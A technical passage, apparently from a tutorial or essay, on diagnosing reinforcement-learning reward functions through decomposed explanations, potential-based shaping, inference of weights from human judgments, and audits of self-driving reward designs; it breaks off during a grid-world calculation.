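Three bars are easy to read, but a reward function with a dozen terms gives a dozen bars. Erwig and colleagues' answer was the *minimal sufficient explanation*, or MSX, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Juozapaitis and colleagues added a matching set of disadvantages. Their definition starts from the total disadvantage of the chosen action:

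$$d = \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i<0} |\Delta_i|$$

The positive part, $\text{MSX}^+$, is the smallest set of components whose differences add up to more than $d$. Adding the advantages from largest to smallest until the sum exceeds $d$ gives this set. On the plaza, $d$ is 4.5 and time alone gives 6, so $\text{MSX}^+$ contains only time. Energy also favours cutting through, but the robot would have done so without it.

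The negative part answers a follow-up question: which disadvantages are serious enough that all of those advantages are needed? One removes the smallest advantage from $\text{MSX}^+$ and adds up the rest:

$$v = \sum_{i\in \text{MSX}^+}\Delta_i \;-\; \min_{i\in \text{MSX}^+}\Delta_i$$

$\text{MSX}^-$ is then the smallest set of disadvantages whose combined size is greater than $v$. On the plaza, removing time from $\text{MSX}^+$ leaves it empty, so $v$ is 0 and $\text{MSX}^-$ contains only near-misses, a disadvantage of 4.5. The whole explanation is that the time saved outweighs the near-misses.

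The result depends on how finely the designer divides the reward, even if the robot's behavior stays the same. Suppose she had split time into time spent moving, with a difference of +3.2, and time spent waiting at crossings, with +2.8. Neither exceeds 4.5 alone or combined with energy, so $\text{MSX}^+$ would now contain both. Removing the smaller leaves a $v$ of 3.2, which near-misses still exceed. If she had also split near-misses into −2.5 for adults and −2 for children, $\text{MSX}^-$ would have to include both.

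The formula also has a small problem when the chosen action has no disadvantages. Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both sets are then empty, but a set has to total more than $d$, which is 0, and an empty set totals only 0. Read literally, the formula picks the single largest advantage. Software should probably handle this case separately and report that the action is at least as good on every component.

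Erwig and colleagues tested how few components the shorter explanation needs. Their agent collected fruit on a grid where lightning could strike and end the game, with one reward component for each of eight pieces of fruit and a ninth for lightning. When they compared moving right with moving up, four disadvantages added up to −0.20, and the explanation needed the three largest advantages, which totaled 0.22, to outweigh them. When they compared right with left, a 0.14 advantage from a single fruit outweighed disadvantages of about −0.12. One component was enough for the vast majority of action pairs.

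Short explanations can omit the term a designer needs to check. Whenever a single advantage is enough to outweigh all the disadvantages, $v$ is 0, and $\text{MSX}^-$ contains only the largest disadvantage, however many others there are. A designer who suspects that the weight on the fourth-largest disadvantage is wrong won't find that disadvantage there. An earlier version of the idea, which Khan and colleagues published for planning problems in 2009, gave longer explanations because it assigned the worst possible value to every reason it left out and had to prove that the chosen action beat all the alternatives rather than just one. For diagnosing a reward, the full set of differences seems safer unless there are too many to read.

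### Imagined gold and a reluctant lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried their method on two simulated tasks. The first, CliffWorld, is a grid containing cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure, each with its own reward component. Gold is worth 10 points and the better treasure 15, and a game ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. The grid is small enough to calculate the correct component values exactly. Over five runs, drDQN and the neural-network version of drSARSA learned the best policy, and their component values came close to the correct ones. HRA failed at the task, and its values remained far from the correct values for the policy it was following.

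HRA's agent would reach the square directly below the treasure, move right into a wall and stay there until time ran out. All three algorithms gave similar values for treasure in this square, but HRA's values also showed extra gold for each of the three moves that did not end the game. The total values alone would have shown only that the agent preferred to stay. The gold component was calculated as if the agent would fetch the gold after bumping into the wall, and the treasure component as if it would go up and take the treasure. If the treasure is the 15-point one, postponing it by a step lowers its value by only 0.15 at their discount factor of 0.99, so even a small amount of wrongly predicted gold was enough to make staying the higher-valued choice. The same error keeps Laroche and colleagues' agent walking into its wall.

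The second task was Lunar Lander, in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. The reward has penalties for crashing and for using the main and side engines, a bonus for landing, and *shaping* terms, which are extra rewards meant to guide learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues split the shaping into four components: tilt, leg contact, distance from the pad and speed. Agents trained with drDQN and drSARSA learned to land reliably, but those trained with HRA got steadily worse.

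HRA's lander either flew out of the frame or toppled over and crashed. Shortly before one crash, the comparison between doing nothing and firing the main engine showed that doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Juozapaitis and colleagues attribute the failures to HRA optimising each component separately. This is a more likely cause than a misspecified reward function, because drDQN landed safely with the same one. Without the drDQN result, an observer might suspect that the penalties for continuing to fly were so large that crashing early lost the least reward.

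HRA also gave large positive values to components that the researchers describe as pure penalties, such as the one for speed. They traced this to Adam, a widely used algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters. Its adaptive step sizes produced small positive values early in training, and the error grew because each estimate feeds into later targets. Such a sign error is hard to spot in a total that mixes bonuses with penalties.

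The researchers were surprised by how much the shaping terms influenced the better agents. When an agent was near the landing pad, they expected the crash penalty to settle the choice between firing the main engine and doing nothing. Instead, the minimal explanation consisted of the shaping terms for speed and distance, and the researchers say this was generally the case elsewhere too. They warn that shaping was dominating the reward the designer cared about.

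The method's developers ran these demonstrations and chose which states to show. Nobody planted a fault to see whether an engineer could find it from the bars, or compared the bars with another debugging tool. The strongest evidence comes from the measurements against exact values in CliffWorld, but these test the accuracy of the component values, not their usefulness.

The shaping result needs particular care because the comparison assumes that the agent does nothing for one step and then resumes its usual policy. If that policy can still land safely, both actions lead to the same landing bonus and neither leads to a crash, so the bars for crashing and landing are close to zero. This would happen even if avoiding crashes were the main influence on the policy as a whole. The one-step assumption doesn't explain why the shaping bars were not also close to zero.

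### Why a shaping bar should be zero

Shaping can produce unintended behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe an experiment in which a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles because researchers rewarded it for riding towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away.

The slides present the solution that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives an additional reward of

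$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, a bicycle that rides in a circle loses as much potential as it gains. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a potential-based reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), they also showed that no other kind of added reward guarantees this in every environment.

The proof has a useful consequence for comparisons between actions. Treat shaping as a reward component of its own and add up its payments from state $s_0$ onwards:

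$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

The first step contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so they cancel. The same happens to every later potential, provided that the final state of an episode has a potential of zero. All that remains is

$$Q_{\text{shaping}}^\pi(s_0,a) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

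The right-hand side doesn't depend on the action or the policy. Klassen's slides give the equivalent result for total values, that shaping lowers every action value in a state by $\Phi(s)$. In a reward difference explanation, the shaping bar is therefore $-\Phi(s_0) + \Phi(s_0) = 0$ for any two actions. If the potential is a sum of terms, such as distance and speed, each term cancels separately, so its bar is also zero.

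Suppose the delivery robot's designer adds shaping based on the distance left to the customer, and the potential at the edge of the plaza is −4. The shaping component should then be +4 whether the robot cuts through the plaza or goes round it. If the learned values are +5 and +3, the shaping bar shows a difference of +2, as large as the whole action gap in the original table. Either the shaping isn't potential-based or the values are wrong.

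The designer can check whether the shaping has the right form by reading the code. If it does, she knows the correct value in advance, and the difference between that and the learned value directly measures how badly the agent has learned that component. She rarely gets such a check for time or near-misses. A large difference would be a good reason to distrust the other components too, though a small one wouldn't prove them right. If the shaping has the wrong form, the shaping bar may be accurate, and the shaping itself may be changing which action is best.

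### What Lunar Lander's code does

The potential in *lunar_lander.py*, the code for the standard version of the game, is

$$\Phi = -100\times\text{distance} - 100\times\text{speed} - 100\times|\text{tilt}| + 10\times\text{legs on the ground}$$

where distance and speed are in the game's rescaled units. At each step the code pays the new potential minus the old one. This looks like potential-based shaping, but the discount factor is missing. The payment can be written as

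$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets is proper shaping. The rest is an extra reward on every step. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes this extra reward 1% of the new state's potential. Without discounting, it would be zero.

The code also departs from the theory at the end of each episode. On the last step it replaces the whole reward with −100 for a crash or +100 for a landing, so the final shaping payment, which should cancel whatever potential is left, never arrives. For an episode of $T$ steps, the shaping component is then worth

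$$Q_{\text{shaping}}^\pi(s_0,a) = -\Phi(s_0) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-1}\Phi(s_k) + \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\Big]$$

The first term still cancels when an investigator subtracts one action's terms from another's. The expression in brackets doesn't cancel, because it depends on the states the lander passes through and on its state just before the end.

The leftover potential can be large. A lander at rest on the pad with both legs down has a potential of about +20, while one about to hit the ground at a rescaled speed of 0.5 has −50 from speed alone. If one action led to that landing and another to that crash, each after 50 steps, the leftover potential would add about 43 points to the shaping bar in favour of the landing. The landing bonus and crash penalty would contribute about 122 points. When both actions lead to a safe landing, the shaping bar should be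 much smaller, although it can still exceed bars that are almost zero.

Non-zero shaping bars are therefore expected in the standard game, so the ones Juozapaitis and colleagues found don't by themselves show that the agent had learned wrong values. They do mean that shaping could in principle change the agent's choices, which supports the warning about shaping, but they don't show how much it affected any particular landing. Juozapaitis and colleagues modified the simulator slightly to separate the components, so their shaping may differ in detail. The clearest test would be to put the discount factor into the formula, correct the last step and retrain. If large shaping bars remained, the learned values would be at fault. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander* would be a convenient place to start because it is a ready-made version of the game that reports landing, shaping and the two fuel costs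 separately.

The code also gives reason to doubt that the positive values for speed are errors. In the standard game, the speed term rewards the agent whenever the lander slows down, so a positive value can be correct. It would be an error if Juozapaitis and colleagues had turned the term into a plain penalty for each step, but then the term would no longer be potential-based. Their diagnosis is safer for the fuel penalties, which can never be positive.

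### Splitting by time instead

A comparison by component shows which kinds of reward two actions lead to, but not when the reward arrives. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the action value by time step instead. For each action, their agent estimates the expected discounted reward at each of the next $N$ steps, plus the total expected after that. These estimates also add up to the ordinary action value.

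Their example is a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the values are close:

| | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down (coins) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up (chest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The split by time shows that both routes collect 4 points before discounting, so the drone chooses the coins only because they come sooner. If the designer dislikes that choice, she should check the discount factor first. A split by component would show coins for one route and a chest for the other, which might mislead her into thinking she had given coins too much weight.

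The training rule resembles drQ's. After each step, the agent discounts the predictions for the next state and moves them one place along the list. It puts the reward it just received in the first place and merges the last two predictions. It picks the next action by the total of that action's predictions, so every entry is a prediction for the same policy. For long tasks, one entry can cover several steps, which keeps the list short but makes it less precise.

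Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for three Atari games to make these predictions. The extra detail didn't seem to harm performance, at least in these games. The new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals, though training ran about 10% slower. The researchers tested whether the agents still played well and whether their total values stayed close to the originals', but not whether the explanations helped anyone find a fault.

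Towers and colleagues' comparison of firing with doing nothing in the submarine game Seaquest illustrates the one-step problem. The predicted reward came slightly later for doing nothing than for firing, and after that the predictions were the same. They suggest that an agent that doesn't fire now will most likely fire a moment later. An investigator who sees two spikes of opposite sign close together, and nothing after them, can suspect that the second-best action is just a delayed version of the chosen one.

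The two kinds of split can be combined. Towers and colleagues leave this for future work, while *TalkToAgent* offers both. For the delivery robot, suppose that crossing the plaza takes 10 units of time, that going round takes 16, and that all the near-misses on either route happen in the first 10. With plausible figures for energy, the weighted differences between cutting through and going round might be:

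| | First 10 units of time | Afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | +6 | +6 |
| Near-misses | −4.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Energy | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Total | −5 | +7 | +2 |

Cutting through is the worse option during the first 10 units. Its advantages come later, when the robot has already delivered the parcel and would otherwise still be on the detour. These figures are undiscounted. If the designer added a discount factor that reduced the later advantage from 7 to less than 5 but barely changed the earlier costs, the robot would go round, even though every reward weight was the same.

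## How can a wrong weight be told from a fair trade-off or a missing term?

To find out what the shopkeeper's objection implies about the weights, the designer can start with the component values alone. Subtracting the values for going round from those for cutting through gives 6 for time, −1.5 for near-misses and 1 for energy:

$$D = (6,\; -1.5,\; 1)$$

With the written weights $w$, the weighted sum of these differences, $w\cdot D$, is the action gap of 2. The robot cut through because this sum is positive. If the shopkeeper is right that it should have gone round, the right weights must make the sum negative. With the other two weights unchanged, the near-miss weight $w_n$ has to satisfy $6 - 1.5\,w_n + 0.5 < 0$, so it must be above 4.33. The designer can do the same sum for each weight in turn:

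| Weight she changes | Written value | Value the objection requires |
|---|---|---|
| Near-misses | 3 | Above 4.33 |
| Time | 1 | Below 0.67 |
| Energy | 0.5 | Below −1.5 |

Only the ratios between weights affect the robot's choices, so raising the near-miss weight has nearly the same effect as lowering the time weight, except that lowering the time weight also makes energy more important relative to time. The energy weight can't be the only wrong weight, since fixing the problem by changing it alone would require making it negative.

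In a space with one axis for each weight, the weights that make $w\cdot D$ zero form a flat surface through the origin. The written weights lie on one side and, according to the objection, the right weights lie on the other. Each side is a *half-space*. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell used such comparisons in 2000 to describe all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a short proof. An optimal action has an action value at least as high as that of any other action in the same state, so if we write both values as weights times component values and subtract, we get $w\cdot D \ge 0$.

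The arithmetic narrows the designer's question about the plaza to whether a near-miss is worth more than 4.33 units of the robot's time, but it doesn't settle who is right. If she thinks a near-miss is worth more than that, her weight of 3 is too low. If she decides that 3 is about right, the robot made a legitimate trade-off by her standards, and she and the shopkeeper have different priorities.

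### What the test assumes

The test is reliable only if the component values are accurate. If the robot has overestimated the detour's time and the true figure is 13, the objection implies only that the near-miss weight should be above 2.33. The written weight of 3 is already above that, so the fault would lie in the training.

The test also assumes that the robot's later behaviour stays the same when a weight changes. Suppose the robot, once on the plaza, can also cross slowly, which takes 13 units of time and 4 of energy and leads to 1.2 near-misses.

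| Near-miss weight | Cross fast | Cross slowly | Go round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −18 | −18.6 | −20 |
| 4.5 | −21 | −20.4 | −20.75 |
| 6 | −24 | −22.2 | −21.5 |

The test compares the detour with a fast crossing, so it predicts that the robot will go round if the designer raises the weight to 4.5. But a retrained robot would cross slowly at that weight, and would go round only if the weight were above 5.

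This assumption does less harm when the aim is to confirm a policy rather than change it. By the policy improvement theorem, if no single departure from a policy would increase the return in any state, no series of departures would either. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) uses this result to design an alignment test for robots. The test compares each action that is optimal under a human's reward function with each action that isn't. The paper proves that if the robot's own reward weights strictly favour the better action every time, all of the robot's optimal policies are also optimal for the human. Without the strictness condition, a robot with every weight at zero would pass despite being indifferent between all actions.

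### When no weight would help

On another day the plaza is nearly empty. Cutting through saves 2 units of time and 1 of energy and adds no near-misses, so $D = (2, 0, 1)$. If the shopkeeper still objects, the right weights would have to satisfy $2w_t + w_e < 0$, where $w_t$ is the time weight and $w_e$ the energy weight, and no non-negative weights can. Cutting through *dominates* going round, meaning it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. If her objection is sound, the reward function lacks a component or defines one badly. The robot's wheels may mark the paving, which no component measures. Or the robot may count a near-miss only when somebody comes within half a metre, while people are jumping out of its way at one metre.

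The designer can make this check without knowing any of the weights, but she must know which direction is good for each component. Fewer near-misses are clearly better. If one component were speed, the good direction would be less obvious, because the shopkeeper might want robots to drive slowly past her tables. A negative weight on speed could then explain her objection.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give an example of a badly defined component, which measures a self-driving car's progress as the fraction of the route it has completed. One car might always stop exactly halfway, while another completes half its trips and never starts the rest. Knox and colleagues would certainly prefer the second car for their own commutes. But both cars complete half a route on average, so they score the same on this component, and no weight on it can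 favour either.

An objection can also point to a missing component even when some weight would satisfy it. If the detour had avoided only 0.02 near-misses instead of 1.5, the shopkeeper's objection would require a near-miss weight above 325. No rule determines which weights are plausible, but a designer who finds 325 absurd should probably look for another difference between the two routes before changing the weight.

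### What many judgments show together

The lunchtime objection sets a lower limit on the near-miss weight but no upper limit. Suppose the shopkeeper then watches the robot cut through a quieter plaza, where $D = (6, -0.5, 1)$, and approves. Her approval requires $6 - 0.5\,w_n + 0.5 > 0$, so the weight must be below 13. If the time and energy weights are right, any near-miss weight between 4.33 and 13 is consistent with both judgments.

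The designer can narrow this range by asking about situations where the remaining weights lead to different choices. On a plaza where $D = (6, -1, 1)$, the robot would switch routes at a near-miss weight of 6.5, so a judgment there would rule out part of the range. She would learn nothing from a street where every weight from 4.33 to 13 leads to the same choice.

A few well-chosen comparisons can be enough to check a robot's weights. In one of Brown and colleagues' grids, a robot has to reach a green square worth 50 points. It loses 1 point for each ordinary square it visits and 50 for each water square. Two questions are enough to check the weights of any robot that acts rationally on these three features: whether it would rather finish than visit more ordinary squares, and whether it would rather visit ordinary squares than water. In a simulated driving task, a six-question test drawn from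 100 simulated human preferences correctly classified every set of weights the researchers tried it on. A test built from real people's preferences in a small pilot study was only 72% accurate.

Judgments can also contradict each other. Suppose the shopkeeper approves when the robot squeezes past a market stall, which saves 3 units of time, adds one near-miss and leaves energy use unchanged. With a time weight of 1, her approval requires a near-miss weight below 3, but her lunchtime objection requires one above 4.33.

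Changing the other weights as well would not help. At the stall she preferred the robot's choice, a difference of $(3, -1, 0)$. At lunchtime she preferred the detour, a difference of $(-6, 1.5, -1)$. If we count the stall one and a half times and add the two together, we get

$$1.5\times(3,\,-1,\,0) + (-6,\,1.5,\,-1) = (-1.5,\; 0,\; -1)$$

Together, her judgments imply giving up time and energy for nothing in return, which no non-negative weights can justify. This is the same dominance check, applied to two judgments at once. Whenever no non-negative weights fit a set of judgments, some combination of this kind has no positive entry, and a computer can search for one using linear programming, a standard optimisation technique.

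The plaza and the stall may differ in something the reward doesn't measure, such as whether people sit down to eat, or the shopkeeper may have been careless one day. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) deals with the same ambiguity in robot arms. In one example, a person pushes an arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's model of what people might care about doesn't include distance from the table. If the robot simply picks the known aim that best fits the push, it will infer the wrong one.

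Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot estimate how well any weighting of its known cost components explains a person's actions. They model the person as choosing an action with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta C}$, where $C$ is the action's cost under some candidate weights and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person acts on those weights. If $\beta$ is zero, the person acts at random. The robot estimates the weights and $\beta$ together, and a low $\beta$ for every candidate suggests that its components don't cover what the person cares about.

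In the nearly empty plaza, the written weights favour cutting through by 2.5. Under the same model with a $\beta$ of 1, somebody who shared those weights would still prefer the detour about 8% of the time, so one objection could be a slip. If the shopkeeper objects every time, the best estimate of $\beta$ is zero, whichever non-negative weights we assume.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can still mistake a missing component for slight noise if its known components happen to explain a person's input fairly well. Having more components increases this risk because there are more ways to fit the same input. The only solution they see is to collect much more input, until no set of weights can explain all of it. In an earlier paper, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the robot learns less from corrections that it can't explain. This limits the damage but doesn't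 identify the missing component.

### When nothing is missing but no weights fit

Contradictory judgments can also come from a consistent person who cares only about the components already in the reward. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two components, and higher is better. Neither of the first two options dominates (4, 4), and someone who wants a tolerable result on both components could sensibly choose it. With positive weights $a$ and $b$, the totals are $10a$, $10b$ and $4(a+b)$. Preferring (4, 4) to (10, 0) requires $b > 1.5a$, and preferring it to (0, 10) requires $a > 1.5b$. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, so a weighted sum never ranks (4, 4) first.

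*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes the *Pareto front*, which contains every option that no other option dominates, from the *convex hull*, which contains only those that some linear weighting would choose. The balanced option is on the front but not on the hull. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) notes that linear weights tend to pick extreme options, and can pick only those when the front curves inwards.

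One alternative is *Chebyshev scalarisation*, which picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result is smallest. With equal weights and an ideal of (10, 10), the largest shortfalls of the three options are 10, 10 and 6, so it picks (4, 4). *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) notes that this method can find every option on the Pareto front, whatever the front's shape. In the paper's example of three decision policies, none of which dominates another, linear weights find only two.

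Switching formulas doesn't always help, though. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared the two in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and Chebyshev scalarisation did better in one experiment while linear weights did better in the other. Chebyshev scalarisation also uses the largest shortfall instead of a sum, so a designer who switched to it could no longer split the action gap into bars that add up to the whole gap.

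Before changing anything, the designer could offer the person a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The toss averages 5 on each component, which dominates (4, 4). If she still prefers (4, 4), she wants every single outcome to be balanced, which linear weights on averages can't represent. If she takes the coin toss, the contradiction has some other cause.

### What choices cannot reveal

Even if a person never makes a mistake, her choices can leave much of her reward function unknown. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that two reward functions can make the same actions optimal in every state and still rank the other policies differently, except in a problem with just one state and two actions. If we know only that the shopkeeper would send the robot round the plaza, we can't tell whether she would rather it cut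 through the plaza or stayed at the depot. Asking her about the options she rejects provides some of the missing information.

An observer can learn more from somebody who sometimes chooses worse actions, but chooses an action less often the further it falls short of the best one. Skalse and Abate prove that such behaviour identifies the reward function except for two kinds of change, provided the observer has the right model of how the person chooses. One is potential-based shaping, and the other is *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Neither changes how the reward function ranks policies in the same environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that ambiguity does no harm if all the remaining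 reward functions lead to the same result. For the same reason, a designer can accept a wide range of near-miss weights if the robot's choices on its actual route don't depend on which one she picks.

Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose each crossing of a plaza has a 10% chance of a near-miss. A penalty of 10 for each near-miss then averages 1 per crossing, so it produces the same behaviour as a flat penalty of 1 per crossing. If the city widens the path and the chance falls to 1%, the near-miss penalty averages only 0.1 per crossing, while the flat penalty is still 1. Skalse and Abate prove that if the probabilities of what follows an action change in even a single state, a reward function inferred beforehand is no longer guaranteed to have the right optimal policies.

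The designer avoids some of this ambiguity by fixing the components in advance, since she already knows that the penalty applies to near-misses and not to crossings. But she may still be unable to separate two weights if their components always change together. If every near-miss makes the robot brake and use 2 extra units of energy, and nothing else affects its energy use, she can learn only the combined penalty for a near-miss and the braking from people's judgments. The separate weights would matter if the robot got a more efficient motor.

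### Weights as exchange rates

People's choices may be consistent with a wide range of weights, so it helps to judge the weights directly as well. With a time weight of 1 and a near-miss weight of 3, the robot will accept one more near-miss to save more than 3 units of time, if energy use is the same. The designer can ask people who use the plaza whether that trade-off is reasonable, without anyone having to watch the robot first.

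Knox and colleagues did something similar with reward functions that researchers had written for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and studied 10 of them closely, often writing to the researchers for details that the publications left out. For nine of the 10 reward functions, they could estimate the total reward for three imaginary drives. The car reaches its destination in the first, drives well until it crashes halfway in the second, and stays parked in the third. They calculated each total from the written reward function, without training an agent.

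Presumably everyone would rather leave a car parked than have it crash, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score. One of the seven came with the driving simulator CARLA. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and, on Knox and colleagues' reading, deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which equals the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. A car that crashes also misses out on the points for the rest of the journey, but driving halfway and then crashing still scores 501 points, compared with 0 for staying parked.

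For the other two reward functions, Knox and colleagues worked out how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better option. If a drive succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a crash halfway, the two options are equally good when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where $G$ is the total reward for a drive. The reward function for LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, gives −120 for staying parked and −31.42 for success. Its penalty for a crash depends on the car's speed, and at the average speed the total is about −2,342. (The paper prints −515.71, but that doesn't match its own result.) The break-even value of $p$ is then 0.9617, or about 25 successful drives for every crash. Each drive covers only 40 metres, so this reward function would rather drive than stay parked as long as the car crashes less than once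 every 1.02 km. The other one, by Isele and colleagues, would accept a crash every 0.11 km.

Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward function, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would be rated acceptable.

These calculations depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, although Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same conclusions. One of the seven reward functions under which a crash was preferable was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The totals also ignore discounting, which nearly all the projects used in training. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, the penalty for a crash ten seconds away shrinks to about 37% of its full value. The crash rates therefore describe the written reward functions and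 may differ from what the trained cars would accept.

The low penalties may have had a practical purpose. If the penalty for crashing is too high, an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues argue that the reward function itself should not depend on how well the agent currently drives. Designers can instead start from a better policy, or add a temporary adjustment that lowers the penalty at first and gradually raises it to its true level. But all eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. A weight chosen this way may suit one learning algorithm on one set of roads without reflecting a trade-off that anyone would defend.

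To make weights easier to judge, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every component in money. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If a unit of the delivery robot's time is worth 20 cents, its near-miss weight of 3 equals 60 cents per near-miss, and the shopkeeper's objection implies a price of at least 87 cents. The designer could ask pedestrians what they would pay to avoid a near-miss. Other outcomes are harder to convert, such as breaking the law, which Knox and colleagues mention and for which the penalty may be a fine, lost time or prison.

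Some components have no sensible weight. Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 publications included reward shaping, for example by rewarding a car for staying in the centre of its lane. People can't easily say how many metres off-centre are as bad as a collision, because they care about lane position mainly as a way of avoiding collisions. Overlapping components also make weights misleading. If one component penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, the reward counts the damage to the car twice, and neither weight alone shows the full penalty for a crash.

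### Showing people the rejected plans

Most people affected by a robot will never see its weights, but they can judge its trade-offs if they see the plans it rejected. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a way to find and explain such plans. It applies to planners, which calculate a policy from an explicit model of the task. In the paper, a robot drives through a building, and its planner minimises a weighted sum of travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness, which depends on how private the areas it enters are.

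For each objective in turn, the planner solves the planning problem again, with the constraint that the new plan must improve that objective by a minimum amount. That objective gets only a small weight, while the others keep their original weights, so the planner looks for a way to achieve the required improvement while worsening the others as little as possible overall. The resulting plan shows what improving that objective would involve, though it is not necessarily the second-best plan by total cost.

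The designer has to choose how much improvement to require. If she requires too little, the alternative may be too similar to the original plan to help people understand the trade-off. If she requires too much, there may be no plan that qualifies. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore let a plan miss the target at a penalty, provided it is still better than the original on that objective. Their constraint can also find balanced options that no linear weights would choose. Starting from (10, 0), a planner that required at least 4 on the second component would find (4, 4).

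The robot then fills in a template that states how much the alternative would improve one objective, how much it would worsen others, and that the improvement isn't worth it. For instance, it might reject a route that is 5 minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. A user can work out that the robot treats one collision as worse than a delay of 12.5 minutes. If no plan can improve an objective, the robot says that the objective already has its best possible value. These explanations don't justify the weights, since "not worth it" only restates them, but they show users specific trade-offs they can dispute.

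Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people recognise a robot with the wrong priorities. They recruited 106 people online and excluded seven who gave invalid answers. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 for each second of travel time, and used it to judge three of the robot's routes. About half of the routes were the best available at those prices, and the planner had produced the rest with different, randomly chosen weights. Everyone saw each route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 of the 99 participants also saw one to three alternatives with explanations. All participants then said whether the robot's route was the best available and how confident they were.

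The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher with the explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. This doesn't mean that people were right 3.8 times as often. The fitted model implies roughly these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot shares the participant's priorities | 68% | 89% |
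| Robot has different priorities | 44% | 75% |

Guessing would have given 50%, so people without explanations probably did no better than chance when the robot had the wrong weights. They could compare the robot's route only with alternatives they found on the map themselves. The improvement with explanations may therefore have come mostly from seeing the alternatives and their numbers, rather than from the robot's reasons for rejecting them. The task was also easier than the shopkeeper's because the value of each outcome was fixed, and participants didn't have to decide how much they minded a collision. The robot's faults were always in the weights, so nobody had to notice a missing component.

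Explanations also raised people's confidence by 0.42 points on a 0-to-4 scale. Whether the robot shared their priorities had no detectable effect on their confidence, though it greatly affected how often they were right.

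## Could the training be at fault instead of the reward?

Sukkerd and colleagues' planner calculated the best route for its weights, so a bad route could only come from bad weights. A robot that learns by trial and error may not find the best route for its weights. Before the designer of the delivery robot changes a weight, she needs to know whether cutting through the plaza is the best choice under the current weights.

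### A pit with a positive reward

Jueng's teaching grid is small enough that this kind of question can be answered exactly. It is five by five, with the start in the top left corner and the goal eight moves away in the bottom right. Reaching the goal gives 10 points, an ordinary move gives −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. Two squares are pits, each four moves from the start, and falling into one ends the episode. A pit normally gives −10, but students can change this.

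Suppose a student changes it to +5. Jueng trained ten agents on this reward for 600 episodes each, with 30% of their moves chosen at random. All ten learned to walk into a pit, and 100% of their training episodes ended in one. The reward function seems to be to blame, and Jueng admits to having thought so at first. But the best possible returns from the start are:

$$\text{Goal: } -0.1\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^6)+10\,\gamma^7 \approx 6.38$$

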